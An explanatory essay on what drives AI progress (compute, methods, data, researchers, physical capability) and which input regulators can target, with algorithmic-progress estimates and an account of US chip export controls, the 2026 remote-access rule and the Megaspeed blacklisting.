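# What drives AI progress, and which input regulation should target: computing power, data, researchers and physical capability

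## The inputs to AI progress and what it means to control one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that people usually think require intelligence, such as writing, translating, programming or recognising what is in a picture. The best-known systems today are general-purpose models, single programs that can do many of these tasks. They have improved quickly, in large part because developers spent money to buy more computer chips, gather more text and images, and hire more researchers to find better methods.

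Governments that want to slow AI down, steer it or keep it from a rival have taken an interest in its inputs. If building a leading model requires a great many chips, a government might be able to hold back such a model by restricting the supply of chips. People make similar arguments, some more plausible than others, about data, researchers and the machines through which an AI system could act on the physical world.

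### How developers make a model

Modern AI rests on deep learning, a method in which a program extracts the rules of a task from examples instead of having developers write them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains how this works. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. Data passes through the layers and comes out as a prediction. During training, an algorithm checks the prediction, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large set of examples. In a network trained on pictures, the early layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without programmers specifying these features.

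Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, used OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 as his example in a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They then trained a network with around 175 billion weights to predict the next word, running it on high-performance computers for days. The finished model could continue a news report or add a stanza to a poem in a particular poet's style. Developers now usually train a model further after this stage, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. Once the model is in use, it computes an answer to each user's request.

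Buchanan summarized this in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad. He acknowledged that computer scientists had long used this division. His contribution was to offer it to policymakers as a list of things they might make policy about.

The word "algorithm" can refer to a trained model or to the method that produces it. Buchanan applied it to GPT-3 itself, weights included. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues reserve it for the method, meaning the network's design and training procedure, and treat the trained model as an output. Their usage is better for thinking about regulation, because stopping people from publishing a method is different from stopping them from sharing a finished model.

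The three parts of the triad are also connected. The amount of computing power (compute) that a training run needs depends on how many weights the network has, how much data the developer uses, how many times the network trains on that data, and how efficient the method is. A developer with a bigger network and more data therefore also needs more chips.

Buchanan's triad leaves out people and energy. Sastry and colleagues treat human capital as a further input that the other three all require, and they point to the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as was available before, but they added an idea. Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, also object to the omission of people, but mostly for the legal reason that an AI system cannot bear liability, so a regulator has to know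 which person or organisation will. That is a fair point about regulation, though it shows little about what drives progress. They also add energy, because governments already decide which power projects go ahead. Energy matters mainly because chips need electricity to run, so it can be counted as part of compute.

The other missing item is physical capability, the means to act on matter, which the longer list also omits. A model can describe a laboratory procedure, but a person or machine still has to carry it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons, but that it remains hard to tell how much material barriers still constrain people who want such weapons. Robots, laboratories and factories limit what a finished system can bring about, although they were not ingredients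 of GPT-3 in the way that text was. They could also limit AI progress itself where it depends on building more chips or power stations.

### Three uses of computing power

A developer can use the chips in a data centre for three jobs. Training compute produces the models that the developer intends to use. Experiment compute lets researchers try out ideas before or alongside the main training run. Inference compute runs finished models.

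AI companies use compute for experiments, which public discussion tends to overlook when it divides compute into training and inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) starts from an estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. Press reports put the company's training compute at $3 billion and its inference at $1.8 billion, with another $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and about $5 billion for research and development altogether. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data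 and models that were never released.

These figures are uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The last quarter is therefore a projection, and nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without that model's family. All of these percentages measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual calculations.

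Even with that correction, a law that counts only the calculations in a final training run would miss most of a developer's research spending. That count could also give a wrong estimate of how much a newcomer needs, because most of the money went on finding out what works, and a competitor who learns this from the leader may be able to skip much of the search.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute goes to inference, which means running models, and cite estimates of 80 to 90% from the chip designer Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI, however, spent well over twice as much on research and development as on inference in 2024. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because cloud companies mostly serve customers who use finished models, while OpenAI was spending heavily on its next ones. OpenAI's inference figure also presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent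 on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. For regulation, it matters more that inference uses a huge amount of compute in total but little per copy. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips.

The three uses also increasingly overlap. When a developer has one model write training material for the next, the chips are running inference for training. The same is largely true of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever worked. AI systems can also help with research, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the compute that runs the AI researchers separately from the compute that runs their experiments. Inference also adds to capability directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from further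 training after the initial stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Different proposals restrict different uses of compute. A limit on the size of a training run targets training compute. A mandatory wait before release delays inference for customers, but may still let the developer keep experimenting and use the new model in-house. Export controls on chips reduce the whole stock, whatever the buyer planned to use it for. A company that is barred from training can use the same chips for experiments instead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, tentatively, that the five developers with the most compute were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI perhaps 10 to 15%. Other users therefore have a good deal of capacity that a leading developer could rent.

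### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress, so that more of the other inputs adds little. Suppose that each experiment in a laboratory takes one researcher and ten chips for a week. With $R$ researchers and $C$ chips, the laboratory completes

$$Y = \min(R,\; C/10)$$

experiments a week. If it has 20 researchers and 100 chips, it completes ten, and half of the researchers have nothing to run. Hiring 20 more changes nothing. Buying 100 more chips doubles the output, and at that point every researcher is busy and further chips are useless. The bottleneck has moved from chips to people.

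Real research is more flexible than this. A clever researcher can design a smaller experiment, or work out on paper that it would fail. Economists describe the flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input replaces another. A standard formula that contains it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}R^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

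where $R$ and $C$ now stand for researchers and compute as multiples of their starting amounts. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the formula turns back into a fixed recipe like the one above.

With compute held constant and $\sigma$ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce about 1.8 times the output, and a hundred times as many produce 1.98 times. Output never quite doubles, however many researchers are added. If $\sigma$ is 2, the same increases multiply output by about 4.3 and 30. When $\sigma$ is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits how much output can grow by adding the other, and above 1 this limit disappears.

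Much therefore depends on $\sigma$, which nobody knows well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers what it calls a first empirical estimate of $\sigma$ for compute and human thinking in leading AI laboratories, but its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, the two inputs replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, $\sigma$ is close to zero, which means they can hardly replace each other. The data on research compute and wages are thin, and the result changes with the assumptions about how research works.

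The bottleneck does not have to be compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several other candidates. Human labour could hold progress back if AI systems can do only some parts of research. A lack of high-quality data could also slow progress, although some economists expect better methods to make up for the shortage.

### What makes an input governable

In most industries, governments regulate the product. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI systems too, but they argue for regulating inputs as well because they think use rules alone would fail against the worst risks. Copies of a model are easy to share or steal, a copy can run on few enough chips to escape notice, and a single use can do harm far from where it happened. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for regulating inputs, since it covers certain precursors as well as the weapons.

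A government can also control an input without banning it. Sastry and colleagues distinguish three things a government might gain from this control. Visibility is knowing who is building what. Allocation is the power to influence which systems get built, when and by whom, for example through subsidies for beneficial uses. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule. A register of large purchases, by itself, gives a government only some visibility.

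Whether any of this is feasible depends, in their account, on four properties of the input.

- Detectability: an outsider can find out that somebody has a large amount of the input or is using it. Finding it is only part of the job, because the same input may serve harmless purposes.
- Excludability: whoever controls the input can stop others from using it. Steel in a locked warehouse is excludable. A recipe on the internet is not, since deleting the original leaves every copy in place.
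- Quantifiability: a regulator can measure the input in a unit that is reasonably objective. Without one, a law cannot say how much is too much and an inspector cannot check.
- Supply chain concentration: only a few firms make the input, or some indispensable part of it, and newcomers cannot quickly join them. A regulator then has few firms to watch, which makes the other three properties easier to exploit.

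Sastry and colleagues drew up these tests while arguing for the governance of compute, and the tests suit physical goods. They don't consider whether a government can enforce its rules. An input could pass all four tests in a country with too few inspectors to regulate it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan said the best argument against the American chip export controls he had helped to introduce was that the United States could write the rules but not enforce them, because the responsible bureau was chronically short of money. He did not accept this argument, which concerns enforcement rather than whether chips matter.

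None of the four properties depends on how much an input contributes to progress, but an input's importance is easy to confuse with how well a government can control it. Buchanan's 2020 Foreign Affairs article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, complained that policymakers were neglecting compute. It argued both that AI progress halts without fast processors, which is a claim about what AI needs, and that compute is a point of leverage between nations, which is a claim about what a state can withhold. Both may be true of chips, but the input that most limits progress may not be the one a government can best control. Good ideas, for example, might be the scarcest input to AI research, and a government can't stop them at the border.

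When a government cannot control the input that limits progress, it can still slow progress by restricting another input, but it has to remove any surplus of that input first. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example now has ten researchers and 200 chips. It completes ten experiments a week and has too few researchers to run more. If the government takes away 50 chips, the laboratory still completes ten. The work slows only when more than 100 chips are gone, and only for as long as the researchers find no way to manage with fewer.

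## How much each input has contributed

A government that wants to slow AI progress by restricting an input would like to know how much that input has contributed so far. Researchers can estimate how many calculations went into a model and test what the model does, but they cannot directly measure the quality of a method. They therefore estimate the contribution of better methods much as economists estimate technology's contribution to economic growth. They work out how much improvement the extra compute should have produced by itself and attribute the rest to better methods.

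### Compute and the remainder

The conventional model, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets it out, is

$$C = A \times T.$$

Here $T$ is training compute, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods. $C$ is capability, measured as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how well the developer uses it. $C$ would rise in proportion to $T$ if methods never changed. If a new method lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the calculations, $A$ has tripled. Researchers do not observe $A$ directly, so they calculate it as $C/T$.

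Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Suppose that it grows five times a year and efficiency three times. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year. Because the two contributions multiply, one has to compare their logarithms, and compute's share of the growth is

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 15} \approx 59\%.$$

If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and compute's share falls to 47%, even though developers added chips equally fast in both cases. Whether compute looks like the larger or smaller contributor therefore depends on the estimate of efficiency growth.

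The remainder also includes much besides clever ideas. Better training text raises $A$, because $T$ reflects the amount of text the network processed, not its quality. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may account for much of the gain. Any compute missing from $T$ also raises $A$. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, looks very efficient because $T$ leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, so finding a gain credited to method may have required a great many chips. The accounting gives no separate figure for researchers, data or experiment compute.

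### How fast methods improve

In an early measurement from 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured contribution of new methods depends on the performance target chosen. Old methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so new methods seem to add little. New methods get nearly all the credit for a hard target, which an old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach.

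For language models, most later work starts from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others for Epoch AI, which found a gain of about three times a year between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other figures: a guess of roughly four times a year by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about three from a paper called *Price of Progress*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Price of Progress* measures the falling cost of running open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware, rather than the compute needed to train a model.

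Estimates that include the later stages of training tend to be higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate of 3.5 times a year and a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI of ten times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at six, and their method shows why the numbers are so loose. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining results from 38 tests. Then they had to work out how far extra compute alone moves a model up that scale. Comparing old models with new ones doesn't reveal this, because developers improved their methods and bought more chips at the same time. So the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama family, where the training recipe stayed the same. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm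 of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of the improvement that compute didn't explain was 0.297 units a year. Matching an old model therefore took less compute each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The estimated gain depends exponentially on the slope, and the slope differs across the three Llama generations. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20 times. After also accounting for statistical uncertainty, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

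The highest figures come from measuring how quickly others can catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of capability with less training compute than any model before them. It put the gain at 16 to 60 times a year. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, and can copy methods or train on a leader's outputs. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on material resembling well-known tests, and many compute for longer before they answer, which can make up for less training. All of this makes the gain look larger, although some of it is real progress for someone who wants a cheap model.

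Putting the catch-up rate of 60 into the worked example would be a mistake, because the resulting 28% share for compute would combine the efficiency gains of small models with the compute growth of the largest ones. For the frontier, the central estimates mostly lie between three and ten, which puts compute's share between about 60% and 40%. The catch-up rate instead helps estimate how long a restriction on compute would keep a given capability away from everybody else, and how soon models below a fixed legal threshold could match those above it.

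### Why some models are better than others

Growth over time is only part of what people want to know. A country that has lost access to the best chips will want to know whether good engineering can make up for them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached this by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and estimated

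$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

The left side of the equation is model $i$'s score $y_i$, corrected for lucky guesses and converted to log-odds, because a score cannot rise above 100% however much compute is used. On the right, $c_i$ is training compute, $\delta_t$ captures whatever helped all the models from one period, and $\nu_j$ captures whatever helped all the models from one developer, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the model.

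Training compute explained 32% of the differences in scores. Company effects explained 13.7%, and progress shared by the whole field explained about 7%. The largest share, 47.4%, was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, training compute explained 45%.

The model-specific share is large partly because of which models are in the sample. Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, where people post modified versions of each other's work. Just 211 base models account for 770 of the leaderboard's entries. Mertens and colleagues assigned each modified version the same quantity of training data as its base, so compute can hardly explain why one version scores higher than another. But the variation also appears among the major developers' own models, where those at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times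 more efficiently than those at the 10th, after allowing for company and release period.

The 7% for shared progress is easy to misread as evidence that better methods contribute little to AI progress. Imagine that every developer adopts a new method on the same day and becomes three times as efficient. All later models are better for it, yet the method explains none of the difference between two models released the following month, because both have it. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 in this sample. Meanwhile, the models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. With budgets that far apart, a factor of 7.5 doesn't do much to explain which models score well. (It would also be rash to turn the 7.5 into an annual rate, because the whole gain had already appeared in models from late 2023 to mid-2024, with no further gain in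 later ones.)

The shares of variation are relevant to an export control aimed at one country, because such a control changes the differences between developers. They are of little use for predicting the effect of a limit that applies to everyone, since that changes the growth of the whole field.

Estimates of the advantage from proprietary know-how put Microsoft at 60.5 times the efficiency of a typical small developer and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, at 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rule out that they have no advantage. The evidence for such know-how is therefore weakest for several of the companies that people most suspect of having it. These estimates also include gains from using larger models to teach smaller ones, so part of the apparent advantage may come from the computing power used to train the larger models.

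Mertens and colleagues attribute far more of the progress at the frontier to scale. They compared the best-scoring model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Scale contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. Scale's share of the explanation for the top score rose from 77% to 88%.

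These percentages are probably too high. Training compute rose by a factor of roughly 5,000 between the two models, whereas growth of five times a year would produce only a 56-fold increase over the sample's full two and a half years. Part of the gap arises because the comparison starts from an openly released model, although OpenAI had launched the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true number were ten times lower and everything else in the regression stayed the same, scale's contribution would drop from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5's use of compute would no longer look so unusually wasteful.

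When Mertens and colleagues left out all the models that depended on such estimates, scale was still the main source of frontier gains. They had excluded reasoning models, which compute at length before answering, because nobody had published how much compute the answers took. When they added ten of these models back, scale accounted for less of the frontier progress but was still the largest contributor. Developers have relied far more on reasoning models since the sample ended, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to progress today.

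Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the sample. Company know-how and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall. When smaller developers are included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The model $C = A \times T$ assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies, and tried to find the inventions responsible for it.

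In one study, researchers swapped one component at a time in a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. A newer activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, changing where the network rescales its internal numbers by 1.87, and a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, by 1.67. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made less than 5% difference.

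The savings also overlapped. Combined with the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time, they came to a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for what they couldn't easily test: better data, better ways of cutting text into pieces, and designs in which only part of the network works on each piece. That brought the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

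To look for the missing gains, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. In both, the error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of compute, in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers and $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs. The transformer's error falls faster, so its advantage widens as budgets grow. If an LSTM has a budget of $C$, a transformer can match it with a budget smaller by the factor

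$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a better one. But older and newer versions of the transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the refinements made since 2017 seem to help about equally at different scales.

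Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose value depends on scale, a rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more data. Guidance from 2020 put most of any extra compute into the network. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, found that the network and the data should grow in equal proportion. The estimate of how much compute this correction saved comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and assumes developers had been following the 2020 guidance.

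When the results are extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total gain of 3,360, measured in logarithms. That total reduces the unexplained part of the 22,000 to a factor of about 6.5.

The study extrapolates a long way, from test networks that used roughly $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP to a 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. Raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, and another version of this check gives a much wider range. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the explained gain in all of these variations, so that conclusion is more reliable than the totals. Still, the study relies on just two changes, from 2017 and 2022, and ends before reasoning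 models arrived.

If the finding is right, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that all use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress comes from adding compute to a method that benefits more from it than LSTMs do.

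A limit on compute could then slow progress more than the standard accounting implies. In the worked example, freezing training compute would cut the growth of effective compute from 15 times a year to three times, because methods would keep improving as before. But if part of the measured growth in $A$ comes from using transformers at ever larger scale, that part would stop when compute stopped growing. Developers might also fail to find the next such method, because one that looks mediocre in a small test may never be tested at large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports research by his team at the University of Chicago showing that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

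An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that progress has favoured large training runs. It illustrates an extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

With $T$ fixed, better methods raise capability only until $A$ equals $T$. But the appendix also offers a rival explanation of the same history. Developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they had the chips and looked for ways to use them, and they may have had little reason to search for methods that get more out of a small run. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers (or AI systems doing research) would have that reason and might find more efficient methods that nobody has looked for so far. Academic laboratories with few chips already work this way to some extent.

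One figure in the same paper gives some support to the rival reading. Between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match that model by a factor of 700. That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year at a scale that is now very modest, whereas the paper uses a rate of 1.5 times a year for small-scale training, taken from Gundlach and colleagues. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-2 was far larger than the networks in the Gundlach experiments. It is also unclear how much of the 700-fold reduction came from what developers learned in larger training runs that a limit would have prevented.

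The two readings differ mainly over how long the extra slowdown would last. Both imply that a sudden limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress at first, because the methods now in use were chosen for growing budgets. If the rival reading is correct, researchers would then make up part of the loss by working on small runs. Nobody yet knows how much, because no leading developer has had to work for years under a fixed compute budget.

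## Controlling chips and data centres

Chinese developers have come closest to working under a lasting limit on compute. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the advanced chips they can buy and the equipment Chinese factories could use to make such chips. Their record is the best available evidence of what happens when a government withholds compute, although the United States has changed the rules several times and enforced them unevenly.

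### From the chip design to the power supply

Nvidia sells the most AI chips, and AMD is its main competitor on the open market. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and Huawei leads in China. Chip designers mostly leave manufacturing to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel run advanced foundries at scale. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of this work and makes the vast majority of Nvidia's AI processors.

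The foundry prints circuits onto silicon by lithography, which uses light to project a pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. The finished processor needs very fast memory beside it, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. Sastry and colleagues describe the whole chain as highly inelastic, meaning output rises slowly even when buyers offer more money.

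Data centres are less concentrated, since many companies build and run them and they get their electricity from many sources. *The Weakest Link*, a 2025 comparison by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and Chinese ones used 140. But China as a whole used about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its government can plan new supply centrally.

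The scarcest of these inputs depends on where the developer is. In China it is chips, since electricity is comparatively plentiful and developers have gone abroad to rent processors they could not buy. The shortage includes high-bandwidth memory, which a Chinese company still needs even if it has a good processor design.

For American companies the answer is less clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation called energy a limit on how fast data centres can grow, but did not measure it against the supply of chips or memory. The industry probably includes both companies whose chips are waiting for a grid connection and companies that have powered buildings but lack chips, or the memory that goes into them. A regulator would need to know which shortage a company faces, because one that is waiting for electricity could lose its surplus chips without slowing down.

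### How compute scores on the four tests

Computing power's greatest advantage as a target for regulation is its concentrated supply chain. A government with influence over ASML, TSMC or the three memory makers can affect nearly every advanced AI chip, and a newcomer would need many years to replace any of these companies.

Computing power is also relatively easy to quantify. American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. TPP is objective, but it leaves out part of what makes a chip useful. Nvidia's H100 and later H200 both score about 16,000, although the H200 has larger, faster memory, which helps a good deal when running a finished model.

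A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. But an outsider who finds one still doesn't know who is using the chips, or whether they are using them to train a model or to recommend videos.

Remote access makes chips less excludable. A guard can keep people away from a chip, but a customer in another country can still use it over a network. Controlling who owns chips therefore isn't enough to control who computes with them, and American policy took several years to reflect this.

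### The American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. In October 2022 it issued rules intended to stop China from buying or making advanced chips, and it strengthened them a year later. In December 2024 it tightened the controls on chipmaking and added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (Holland & Knight, 2024). Its definition of an advanced logic chip includes chips made with 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which foundries had been using for about a decade.

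The rules on finished chips have since loosened. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Licensing records released by a congressional committee chairman show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said that it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore reflect what Washington was willing to allow rather than what Chinese developers received.

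A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China.

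"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, either at one site or across sites that work as a single pool. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, 90 days of training comes to

$$7.5\times10^{17} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^{6} \approx 2.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

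This is about seven times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, but far less than a frontier model needs today. A Chinese customer below the threshold can run many experiments but cannot train a leading model in a reasonable time.

The rule makes exporters do much of the checking. They must find out whether a data centre's operator knows who owns and controls its customers. If the operator can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control also continues after the sale. An operator who later starts renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese company needs authorisation for chips it installed long before, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. Operators who already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,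 to obtain a licence. Compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, is exempt if somebody files a report.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered chips bought on behalf of Chinese companies, including when a Chinese company is the main remote user. A company that relied on the earlier advice might reasonably challenge that claim in court.

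The rule also extends tracking. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. For these exempt shipments, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, product and quantity. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. In the US Congress, the proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify that chips stay in authorised places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Within the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

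### Megaspeed and enforcement

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and it complies with US export controls.

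The investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), citing a government statement, reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list a month later. The Justice Department later took the lead. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. American suppliers must now apply for licences to sell to them, which officials will probably refuse. By then, a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had drawn Congress's attention to the case. These were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*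 (2026).

People also disagree about what the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that it would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Commerce Department had left out a designation that extends such listings to certain foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate worldwide rule already covers those processors, and that under the listing officials refuse licences by default. The article seems right about the best chips.

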